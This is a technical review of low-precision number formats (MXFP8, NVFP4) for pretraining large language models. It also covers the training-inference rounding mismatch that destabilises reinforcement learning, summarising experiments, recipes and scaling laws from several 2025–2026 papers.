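Mishra, Stosic and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using MXFP8 in both the forward and backward passes. Its perplexity stayed within 0.5 percent of a BF16 model's throughout training, and the two models' benchmark scores matched.

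The recipe uses E4M3 for everything it converts, including gradients. Within a block of 32 numbers, E4M3's range is wide enough, so its extra significand bit is more useful than E5M2's extra exponent bit. Both formats worked equally well for gradients in a model with 843 million weights, but E5M2 gradients made a model with 8 billion weights substantially worse.

The recipe also uses NVIDIA's rounded-up block scales. With the standard's rule, the model with 843 million weights trained visibly worse than in BF16, and rounding up fixed the problem.

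All multiplications by weight matrices inside the model's blocks run in MXFP8, whereas with per-tensor scaling some blocks had to stay in higher precision. The model still uses higher precision for the softmax, the activation functions, the input and output layers, and the multiplications between queries, keys and values.

The recipe uses extra memory because it stores two copies of each tensor, one converted along its rows and the other along its columns. The program needs both because the 32 numbers in a block have to lie along the direction in which the matrix unit adds up products, and this direction differs between the forward and backward passes.

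Mishra and colleagues ran the training on Hopper GPUs, which have no hardware for MXFP8. They converted the inputs to MXFP8 and back to BF16, then multiplied them in BF16. The results are probably no better than they would have been on Blackwell, because Hopper's 16-bit units and Blackwell's 8-bit units both add with 25 fractional bits.

It is less clear why this run was stable when so many of Su's were not. NVIDIA rounded the scales up and left much of the attention calculation in higher precision. Su and colleagues followed the standard's rule for scales and converted the inputs of every matrix multiplication, as well as the layer-normalisation weights. NVIDIA's comparison suggests the choice of scale matters a great deal, but doubling the scale did not stabilise Su's small network. Neither group tested the other differences separately in a run as large as NVIDIA's long one.

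## Training in 4 bits

NVFP4 arithmetic has three times the peak speed of MXFP8 on NVIDIA's GB300 chips, but a training program cannot simply replace one format with the other. When NVIDIA converted the inputs of every weight-matrix multiplication to NVFP4 and rounded them all to nearest, its models diverged early in training. Successful recipes use different rounding methods in the forward and backward passes, and most keep some layers in higher precision.

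### Three matrix products per layer

Each training step computes three matrix products for a layer's weight matrix. In the table, X denotes the layer's input activations, W its weights, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

| Product | NVIDIA's name | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fprop | X and W | The layer's output |
| Input gradient | Dgrad | G and W | The gradient that the previous layer needs |
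| Weight gradient | Wgrad | G and X | The gradient that updates W |

NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, uses NVFP4 for both inputs of each matrix product and BF16 or FP32 for the result. Each tensor is used in two products, and its blocks run in a different direction in each, as in MXFP8 training. The recipe keeps the running sums of weight gradients and the optimizer's data in FP32. It also leaves the same parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits as 8-bit recipes do.

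### Small error forward, small bias backward

The forward pass produces the model's predictions, so a rounding error there makes them worse whether it is upward or downward. Rounding to nearest works best for the forward pass because it gives the smallest errors.

In the backward pass, the size of a single error matters less. Each entry of the weight gradient is a sum over all tokens in a batch, about six million in NVIDIA's largest test, and each weight accumulates many such gradients over the run. Random errors mostly cancel in these sums, while a bias pushes every update in the same direction. Most 4-bit recipes therefore round gradients stochastically to avoid bias, even though this makes individual errors larger. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVFP4's mean squared error on normally distributed numbers was 0.0090 with rounding to nearest and 0.0235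 with stochastic rounding.

NVIDIA tested stochastic rounding on different tensors of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Training was stable with stochastic rounding on the gradients alone, but diverged with it on the activations or the weights.

### Square blocks for the weights

Because blocks run in different directions in the two passes, a weight can have two different 4-bit values. Suppose a weight of 1 is in a forward block whose largest value is 6 and a backward block whose largest value is 30. In the forward pass the scale is 1, and NVFP4 stores the weight as 1. In the backward pass the scale is 5, so the weight becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The backward pass then computes gradients for a different function from the one that produced the predictions.

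NVIDIA's remedy gives each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. In the example, the 30 would make the weight round to zero in both passes. But an outlier can now affect 255 other weights instead of 15. Panferov and colleagues found that, for normally distributed numbers, square blocks raised the mean squared error from 0.0090 to 0.0124.

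In NVIDIA's tests on a model with 1.2 billion weights, square blocks gave a lower loss than ordinary blocks that differed between the passes, even though square blocks add error. NVIDIA suggests that weights tolerate coarse scales because training can adjust the weights to the values available. Activations that differed between the passes did little harm until the learning rate fell near the end of the run, so NVIDIA keeps the ordinary blocks of 16 for activations and gradients.

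### Spreading outliers with Hadamard transforms

A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block by adding and subtracting them. For four numbers it is

`(a, b, c, d) → ½ × (a+b+c+d, a−b+c−d, a+b−c−d, a−b−c+d)`

This turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), so the outlier is gone. The transform leaves dot products unchanged if the program applies it to both lists. For example, it turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (5, −1, −2, 0), and the dot product is 8 before and after:

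- 8×1 + 0×2 + 0×3 + 0×4 = 8
- 4×5 + 4×(−1) + 4×(−2) + 4×0 = 8

The program can therefore round the transformed numbers to 4 bits and multiply them without reversing the transform. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that transforming only one of the two inputs would change the gradient itself.

The transform can also create outliers. For example, it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). To make such patterns unlikely, the program first flips the signs at randomly chosen positions, using the same positions for both inputs. Flipping the second sign in this example gives (4, −4, 4, 4), which the transform turns into (4, 4, −4, 4). NVIDIA found that, for its 12-billion-weight model, choosing the signs randomly once worked as well as choosing them again each time, while leaving out the sign flips made the model worse. It saw no difference with its 1.2-billion-weight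 model.

Transform size also mattered only in the larger model. There, transforms over 4 numbers gave a higher loss than transforms over 16, and transforms over 128 were only slightly better than 16. NVIDIA chose 16, which takes less computation than 128.

The recipe transforms only the inputs of the weight-gradient product. The other two products would require transforming the weights along two different directions, which would undo the consistency that the square blocks provide. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, transforming the inputs of either of these products raised the loss. NVIDIA suspects that the transform adds rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit of removing outliers.

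According to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), stochastic rounding alone can add enough noise to destabilise training, and the transform also reduces this noise by making the gradients more even.

### Layers that stay in BF16

The techniques above are not enough if every layer is in 4 bits. NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model trained stably when the last four blocks stayed in BF16, but not when the first four did. The last layers had the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients. For the 12-billion-weight model, NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, about 16 percent of the layers it could have converted. A later test suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough.

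### The 12-billion-weight run

NVIDIA trained this model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 run of the same length. The NVFP4 loss stayed less than 1 percent above the FP8 loss for most of the run, but the difference grew to slightly more than 1.5 percent as the learning rate fell over the last fifth of the run. NVIDIA also continued training from the model at 3.43 trillion tokens with one technique removed at a time. Removing any one of stochastic rounding, the transforms or the square blocks made the loss worse.

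Benchmark scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model was slightly better in mathematics, but its coding average was 56.7 percent, compared with 59.5 for the FP8 model, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. NVIDIA ran both models in BF16 for these tests, so the scores measure the effect of 4-bit training, not 4-bit inference.

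When NVIDIA switched its 4-bit run to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, just after the learning rate began to fall, the final loss matched that of the FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass reduced the loss difference from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and put only about 6 percent of the run's computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass did not help. This supports the idea that rounding error in the forward pass causes most of the loss difference once the gradients are nearly unbiased.

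NVIDIA also used the recipe to compare NVFP4 with MXFP4 in a model with 8 billion weights. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap was about 1.5 percent with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. Both formats run at the same speed on Blackwell, so the extra tokens would add about a third to the training time.

### Unbiased gradients with less noise

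Quartet II replaces stochastic rounding with a method called MS-EDEN, which is also unbiased but has much smaller errors. It adapts an earlier technique for compressing the gradients that computers send one another. For each input of the two backward products, the program goes through these steps:

1. Apply a Hadamard transform with random signs to groups of 128 numbers.
2. Convert the result to NVFP4, rounding to nearest.
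3. For each block of 16, calculate a correction factor, the dot product of the transformed block with itself divided by its dot product with the rounded block.
4. Multiply the block's scale by this factor and round the new scale stochastically to E4M3.

Suppose a transformed block contains 6, 2.4 and 1.2, with the rest zeros, and its scale is 1. Rounding gives 6, 2 and 1, so the numbers are too small on the whole. The correction factor is

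`(6×6 + 2.4×2.4 + 1.2×1.2) / (6×6 + 2.4×2 + 1.2×1) = 43.2 / 42 ≈ 1.029`

E4M3 has no number between 1 and 1.125, so the scale becomes 1.125 about 23 percent of the time and stays 1 otherwise. On average, the correction gives the rounded block the right size along the direction of the original block. The remaining error points in a direction that depends on the random signs, so it averages out over many steps. In theory, the method is exactly unbiased only for very long lists, but groups of 64 or more are close enough in practice.

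MS-EDEN adds little noise because it applies random rounding only to the 8-bit scales. On normally distributed numbers, its mean squared error was 0.0094, compared with 0.0090 for rounding to nearest.

MS-EDEN must transform the weights for the input-gradient product, so they get new 4-bit values in the backward pass and square blocks are no longer useful. Quartet II therefore uses ordinary blocks in the forward pass, where they are more accurate than square ones, and chooses their scales with Four Over Six. For the backward pass, it rounds the already rounded weights again. Panferov and colleagues advise against using Four Over Six for gradients because it picks the candidate with the smaller error, which introduces a bias even if both candidates are unbiased.

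Quartet II's loss gap was at least 20 percent smaller than that of earlier recipes in models with 30 to 200 million weights, and 15 to 25 percent smaller in models with up to 1.9 billion weights trained on up to 38 billion tokens. But the conversions take time. On a B200, the small layers of a 1-billion-weight model ran little or no faster than in BF16, while layers from a 22-billion-weight model ran up to 2.5 times as fast. The theoretical limit is 4 times.

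In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of both recipes separately. They trained a model with 430 million weights on 12.8 billion tokens, using each combination of interest. The table gives the loss gap.

| Forward pass | Backward in BF16 | Stochastic rounding alone | Stochastic rounding and Hadamard transform | MS-EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
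| BF16 | 0 | 0.72% | 0.32% | 0.36% |
| NVFP4, ordinary blocks, Four Over Six | 0.94% | 1.42% | 1.14% | 1.07% |
| NVFP4, square blocks | 1.22% | 1.69% | 1.41% | Not tested |

Using 4 bits only in the forward pass degraded training more than using them only in the backward pass. Most of Quartet II's advantage over NVIDIA's recipe also came from the forward pass. Replacing MS-EDEN with transforms and stochastic rounding widened the gap by only 0.07 percentage points, and going back to square blocks widened it by another 0.27.

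*TetraJet-v2*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, addresses another problem, oscillating weights. If a weight lies near the midpoint between two 4-bit values, tiny updates can flip its rounded value back and forth. TetraJet-v2 suppresses these oscillations and stores outliers more accurately. In models with up to 370 million weights, it reduced the gap to BF16 by an average of 51.3 percent compared with earlier methods, and ran 1.67 times as fast as FP8. Panferov and colleagues tested only a simplified version without the special treatment of outliers, because that treatment would have needed much more complicated kernels.

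### The recipes over a trillion tokens

Agrusa and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA and the group behind Quartet II, compared the recipes on two larger models. One had 8 billion weights. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks (experts), so only about 3 billion of its about 30 billion weights were active for each token.

Their own recipe, Mosaic NVFP4, uses MS-EDEN for the gradients and Four Over Six for the weights and activations in both the forward and backward passes. It applies Hadamard transforms to blocks of 128 numbers in both matrix products of the backward pass, and keeps the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap was below 1.2 percent for the 8-billion-weight model and below 0.81 percent for the mixture-of-experts model. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points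 smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. Repeated runs differed by at most about 0.06 percent, so the improvements are probably real. Benchmark scores did not improve consistently, and most differences were within the noise.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to MS-EDEN, because the largest improvement came from a step that both replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN and added Four Over Six to the other backward tensors. In a separate test with the last layers in BF16, several backward methods gave indistinguishable loss curves, including one whose gradients were biased because it used Four Over Six for them. MS-EDEN gradients had a small advantage only when every layer was in 4 bits. By contrast, dropping stochastic rounding after 3.43 trillion tokens raised the loss in NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run.

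No rounding method made up for the lack of BF16 layers. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-weight model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even under the Mosaic recipe. Panferov and colleagues had trained their models without BF16 layers, but in much shorter runs. The recipes' rankings didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Before then, weaker recipes often looked better than the strongest one, partly because of chance differences in the random signs.

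Many proposals have not passed that point. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also uses NVFP4 for attention and the optimizer's data. Its model with 3 billion weights had a loss within 0.838 percent of the BF16 loss, but was trained on only 64 billion tokens.

### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA has since trained two much larger mixture-of-experts models with its 2025 recipe. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, has 120 billion weights and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its training remained stable, but the share of weights with a gradient of exactly zero grew to 7 percent. NVIDIA's paper *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a test of the cause on a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. After a trillion tokens, NVFP4 training had produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 training. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained NVFP4 model to BF16, the number of zeros returned to normal. Many of the BF16 gradients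 were smaller than 10⁻¹², so 4-bit rounding had probably turned tiny gradients into zeros.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The last 15 percent of its layers, the attention layers and several other parts stayed in higher precision. Because a complete BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, NVIDIA copied the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens.

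| Copy made at | Loss gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Loss gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The gaps averaged below 0.4 percent, less than in NVIDIA's smaller models. The full effect of 4-bit training may be larger, because each BF16 copy started from weights already trained in 4 bits on trillions of tokens, and the first two gaps were still growing. By the last row, both the NVFP4 model and its BF16 copy were diverging and their losses rose together, so the 0.03 percent gap there does not show that 4-bit training was working.

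This was the second of two divergences in the run. The first came at about 8 trillion tokens, when the loss rose after NVIDIA changed the format for summing the output layer's gradients from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. Nemotron 3 Ultra has two extra parts that share this output layer and learn to predict tokens further ahead. Their losses count for only a twentieth as much as the main loss, so their gradients were small and were essentially lost in the BF16 sum. Rounding in this 16-bit sum, rather than in the 4-bit products, caused the failure. The loss of one of the extra parts began to spike before the main loss rose. Training recovered after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32.

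NVIDIA did not find the cause of the divergence at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it. Going back to the 15-trillion-token point and lowering the learning rate from there helped, so NVIDIA ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

Signs of trouble had appeared earlier, when the activations of the early layers began to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and then spiked at about 11 trillion. The load in the first layer with experts had also become increasingly uneven, and by 12 trillion tokens of training the busiest expert was receiving about 12 times the average number of tokens. The BF16 copy shows that the divergence could continue without 4-bit rounding. But because the copy started only at 16 trillion tokens, it doesn't rule out that earlier 4-bit training had helped bring the model to that state.

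### Scaling laws for low precision

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to small runs and use it to plan large ones. In several scaling laws, rounding in the forward pass has the same effect on loss as making the model smaller. Castro and colleagues, who developed the original Quartet recipe for MXFP4, also modeled rounding in the backward pass as a reduction in training data. Under these laws, a larger model or more tokens can make up for low precision.

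Kim and colleagues add two terms that do not shrink with scale:

`L = (A × (ρ_N × N)^−α + B × (ρ_D × D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E`

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that even an ideal model would have. The factors ρ_N and ρ_D reduce N and D to account for rounding in the forward and backward passes. The new terms ε_f and ε_b are the persistent errors from the two passes, and the other letters are fitted constants.

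Rounding can cause a persistent error, as in a model with a single weight whose ideal value is 1/4 and a loss equal to the squared distance from it. The forward pass rounds the weight to a whole number, so the best available value is 0. Training updates an unrounded copy of the weight but computes the gradient at the rounded value. While the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the copy up. When the copy reaches 1/2, it rounds to 1, and the gradient pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, so the average loss is 3/16, compared with 1/16 if the weight stayed at 0. A smaller learning rate makes the copy move in smaller steps around 1/2, but the cycle stays the same.

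The law predicted the losses of larger models and longer runs better than Castro's, with a mean squared error 1.6 to 11 times smaller. The evidence is stronger for a persistent forward error than for a persistent backward one, because removing ε_f from the formula roughly tripled the average prediction error, while removing ε_b raised it by 9 percent.

The law also implies that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas an earlier law by Kumar and colleagues implied that it stays the same. As models and datasets grow, the other terms shrink but the persistent errors remain, so the faster arithmetic eventually stops making up for them. If NVFP4 training runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 training 1.8 times as fast, then under the law MXFP8 is preferable in the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations and in both passes above about 5 × 10²².

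Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active weight per token, so 4 bits would have been a poor choice according to the law. But the largest runs used to fit the law were more than 30,000 times smaller, and the gap measured in Ultra does not suggest a growing penalty. The law's result also depends on the assumed speeds, and the GB300's peak rates favour NVFP4 more than those assumed.

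For smaller budgets, Kim and colleagues recommend using 4 bits first in the backward pass, which has twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and, in their fit, about half the persistent error. They also recommend keeping the first and last blocks in MXFP8 there. With half of the blocks in NVFP4, this gave 33 percent of the full loss penalty, compared with 71 percent when the middle blocks stayed in MXFP8.

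### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab made the opposite choice for its mixture-of-experts model Inkling 2 Small, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass of the experts and MXFP8 in the backward pass. Its main concern in the backward pass was bias, which it reduced further with stochastic rounding. It also wanted to use the same number formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, so that the finished model would work in 4 bits without conversion.

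In its largest jobs, pretraining ran 8 percent faster than with MXFP8 throughout, although NVFP4's peak rate on the GB300 is three times that of MXFP8. Even if a training step consisted entirely of the three matrix products, tripling the speed of the forward one would make the step only 29 percent faster, because the other two would take as long as before. An 8 percent gain would result if the work that took about 11 percent of the original time ran three times as fast.

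The rest of the step includes attention, the conversion of numbers to 4 bits, and communication. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts are on different chips, so the chips constantly send activations to one another. Once the arithmetic was faster, this traffic became a bottleneck, so Thinking Machines Lab quantized the transmitted numbers as well. The gain was larger in reinforcement learning, at 20 percent, because the model also has to generate long texts, and 4-bit weights take less time to read from memory.

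## Reinforcement learning with two programs that round differently

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers and learns from their scores. Most systems use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. Both programs hold the same weights, but they round in different places and add in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. This training-inference mismatch can cause a run to lose most of its gains after hundreds of steps of improvement.

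### One training step

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, a step goes like this:

1. The inference program generates several answers to each problem, one token at a time.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program reads the finished answers and recomputes the probability of every token, processing the tokens in parallel.
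4. It updates the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely.
5. The system copies the new weights to the inference program.

Inference programs such as vLLM generate text much faster than training programs, but they cannot compute gradients. The aim is to raise the average reward, and the standard formula for this, the policy gradient, is

`gradient = average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y), over answers y drawn from π`

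Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the training program computes for it, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. But the inference program generates the answers, and it computes slightly different probabilities μ(y), so the system averages the same quantity over answers drawn from μ. This gives the right gradient only if μ and π are equal.

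### A push that has nothing to do with the reward

Suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The model has to choose between two tokens, A and B, and the training program gives each a probability of 0.5. Drawing A pushes A's score up by 0.5, and drawing B pushes it down by 0.5. If the system draws both equally often, the average push is zero. But if the inference program gives A a probability of 0.51, the average is

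`0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01`

Training then makes A more likely only because of rounding. The new weights go to the inference program, which may again give A a slightly too high probability, in which case training makes A even more likely.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push "drift". They show that the average update at each token equals the average reward times the drift, plus a term that depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. Only the second term carries useful information. To test the idea, they slightly altered the inference program's copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when they subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same problem. Subtraction shrinks the first term but does not remove it, because the expected reward halfway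 through a promising answer is still above average.

### How small differences add up

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If π is 1.001 times μ for every token of a 10,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. If the errors are random and equally likely to raise or lower the ratio, its logarithm is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the ratio stays within roughly 10 percent of 1.

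Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured the difference in BF16 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. The logarithm of μ/π averaged 0.00065 per token but 3.65 per answer, which corresponds to a factor of about 38. For Qwen3-8B-Base, which wrote much shorter answers, the factor was about 1.5.

The inference program more often samples tokens whose probabilities it overestimates, so it gives its own answers higher probabilities on average even if the rounding errors are random. These averages therefore do not prove that the rounding is biased.

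### Reweighting the answers

Importance sampling corrects the gradient by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). In the two-token example, the weights are 0.5/0.51 for A and 0.5/0.49 for B, which make the average push zero again.

The correction is exact on average, but a single answer with a ratio in the thousands can dominate an update. Most systems therefore limit the ratio. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above a cap with the cap, and masked importance sampling discards any answer or token whose ratio exceeds it. Both bring back some bias. Many systems also calculate a separate ratio for each token, which keeps the ratios small but does not correct for the earlier part of the answer also having come from μ.

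Qi and colleagues estimate that common versions of the correction add about 25 percent to the computation needed for training, because the training program needs an extra forward pass. They also point out that the correction optimizes the model as the training program computes it, although users get the inference program's results.

A fixed cap also treats tokens unequally. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the ratio for a token as

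`π/μ = p + (1 − p) × e^ε`

where p is the training program's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They found that the typical size of ε hardly depends on p. But the same ε of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.58 when p is 0.1 and only 1.006 when p is 0.99, so a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their method instead uses a cap of 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), with a small minimum for the last factor. On the smallest of three models, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks to 34.8 percent, compared with 31.0 without correction and 31.4 with a fixed cap of 2. An older method, which ignores tokens with ratios outside a fixed interval, came close at 34.2.

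Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts the average push under μ instead of using ratios. In the two-token example, that average is 0.01. The method needs the inference program's probabilities for tokens other than the one it drew, but storing the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens was enough.

### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. It rounds more coarsely than FP16, so the two programs' results differ more when they round differently. BF16's wider range matters less in reinforcement learning, because pretraining has already settled the size of the weights and activations, and loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. On the small DeepSeek model, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

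The training test used 1,460 problems from a standard mathematics collection, each of which the model had solved in 20 to 80 percent of 40 attempts. A sound algorithm should get close to 100 percent on these. The first two rows of the table give results from two software packages. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
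| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated ratio per token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, masked ratio per answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with plain importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The best BF16 method scored 34 percent on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and FP16 scored 39 percent. FP16 also improved training in a model with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. BF16 training was stable when the inference program used FP32, but generating answers then took almost three times as long.

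Higher precision alone barely changed the model's scores. Before any reinforcement learning, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the small DeepSeek model scored 29.9 percent on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 22.6 percent in BF16 and 20.1 in FP16. FP16's advantage therefore arises during training.

Other groups have had less success with FP16. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both formats, and the FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had. Yu and colleagues found that FP16 raised the average scores of their three models by at most 0.3 points over uncorrected training, less than the variation between repeated runs. But their uncorrected models all finished better than they had started, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether FP16 prevents collapse.

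### Where the programs round

Two BF16 programs can differ in how often they round. In eager execution, a program runs its operations one at a time and rounds each intermediate result to BF16. A compiler can instead fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results in FP32 and rounds only the final result to BF16.

Ke and colleagues trained the small DeepSeek model with all four combinations of compiled and eager execution for the training and inference programs. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different modes. When the training program was eager, switching the inference program from compiled to eager prevented the collapse even though it added rounding, so low precision cannot be the whole explanation.

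They then looked for the places where compilation changes the rounding, and found three. One is the rotary embedding, which tells the model where each token is in the text by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. Each rotation computes sums and differences of products, such as

`a × cos θ − b × sin θ`

If the two products are 3.2 and 3.1, their exact difference is 0.1. A fused kernel subtracts before rounding, which gives 0.1001 in BF16. An eager program first rounds the products to 3.203125 and 3.09375, so it gets 0.1094, which is more than 9 percent too large.

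The other two places are the SwiGLU activation function and the step that adds a layer's output to the running activations and normalises the sum. Ke and colleagues changed the training program to keep intermediate results in FP32 in these places, as the compiled inference program did. They did not change the matrix multiplications, the core attention kernels or the learning algorithm.

With the default settings, all four models collapsed. Aligning only the rotary embedding prevented this in every run and added 0.90 to 2.04 percent to the training computation. Aligning all three places also prevented it, but added 5.33 to 10.92 percent. The experiments didn't include training with only one of the other two places aligned, so that might also prevent collapse. All the models belonged to the Qwen family, and all the training problems were mathematical.

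Aligning the rotary embedding reduced the average mismatch by only 22 percent in the DeepSeek model, 9 percent in Qwen3-8B-Base and 3 percent in Qwen3-1.7B. Some errors apparently do much more damage than others of the same size. One possible reason is that the products in the rotary embedding fall in a regular pattern between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Such patterns can bias rounding to nearest, as Qiu and Yao found in flash attention. But the pattern was even stronger in the sums of the running activations, and Ke and colleagues did not trace the collapse to a particular bias.

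### Two programs with identical results

The most direct test is to remove the mismatch. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* by writing VeXact, an inference program that uses the same model code and kernels as the training program. The kernels are batch-invariant, so the result for one input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch. The two programs then compute the same probabilities to the last bit.

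One experiment compared VeXact with vLLM on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, using a simple policy gradient and no correction. With vLLM, training began to deteriorate after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. The results differed in the same way on a model with 1.7 billion weights.

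Another test checked whether updates had the intended effect on the inference program. A token's probability could move in the wrong direction, such as when it fell for a token in a well-rewarded answer. Over the first ten steps, this happened to 17.3 percent of token probabilities with vLLM and to none with VeXact.

Ke and colleagues built a similar system, and it was stable for all four of their models. Such systems are slower because batch-invariant kernels have to add numbers in a fixed order even when another order would be faster. Zhong and colleagues also found that a correction could nearly match the results of exact agreement. The best combination capped the ratio for each token and rejected answers whose total mismatch was too large. However, they could compare the settings against VeXact's results, which most teams would not have.

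### A lower learning rate

Zhang and colleagues see the mismatch as a problem of optimization. In their runs, the mismatch and gradient size grew together until training collapsed at around step 300. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small, even though the number formats and programs did not change.

A permanently low learning rate wastes time early in training, so they looked for a warning sign and found that the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000 at around step 100, long before the collapse. They also derived an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Length counts twice because every token adds its own error, and as the answer gets longer, the text before each new token drifts further from what the training program would have generated.

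The schedule starts lowering the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step at which the answers grew longer, halving it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and also the 4-billion-weight model in FP16. The multiplier of 1.8 is based on only two models.

### Do the explanations conflict?

The experiments with identical probabilities are the strongest evidence about the cause, because they remove the mismatch without changing the learning algorithm. BF16 training was stable in these experiments, so BF16 does not cause collapse by itself. It increases the differences between the programs, and using FP16 is an easy way to reduce them. This conclusion is consistent with Qi and colleagues' results but contradicts their claim about the root cause.

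Zhang and colleagues' results are also compatible with mismatch as the cause. The mismatch may start the instability, while the learning rate and answer length determine whether training collapses. They did not train with identical probabilities, so they cannot show that their runs would have collapsed without a mismatch. They argue on theoretical grounds that a lower learning rate reduces the harm from noise faster than it reduces progress. But a steady drift would shrink only in proportion to progress, so the argument does not fully explain why a lower rate helps.

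Experiments with truncated ratios for single tokens gave conflicting results. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this correction only delayed the collapse, while in Zhang and colleagues' tests it was the only form of importance sampling that prevented it. The two groups used different models and training problems, and Qi's group made four weight updates for each batch of answers while Zhang's made one, so a correction that works in one system may fail in another.

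### When the programs choose different experts

The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which score the experts in a layer and use only the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can make the two programs choose different experts, and their results then differ by much more than a rounding error.

Yu and colleagues measured how often the two programs chose different experts in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 24 layers and picks four experts in each. They ran both programs in BF16 and compared the choices at 6,000 positions in generated text. The programs chose different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they agreed in all 24 layers at 8 percent of the positions.

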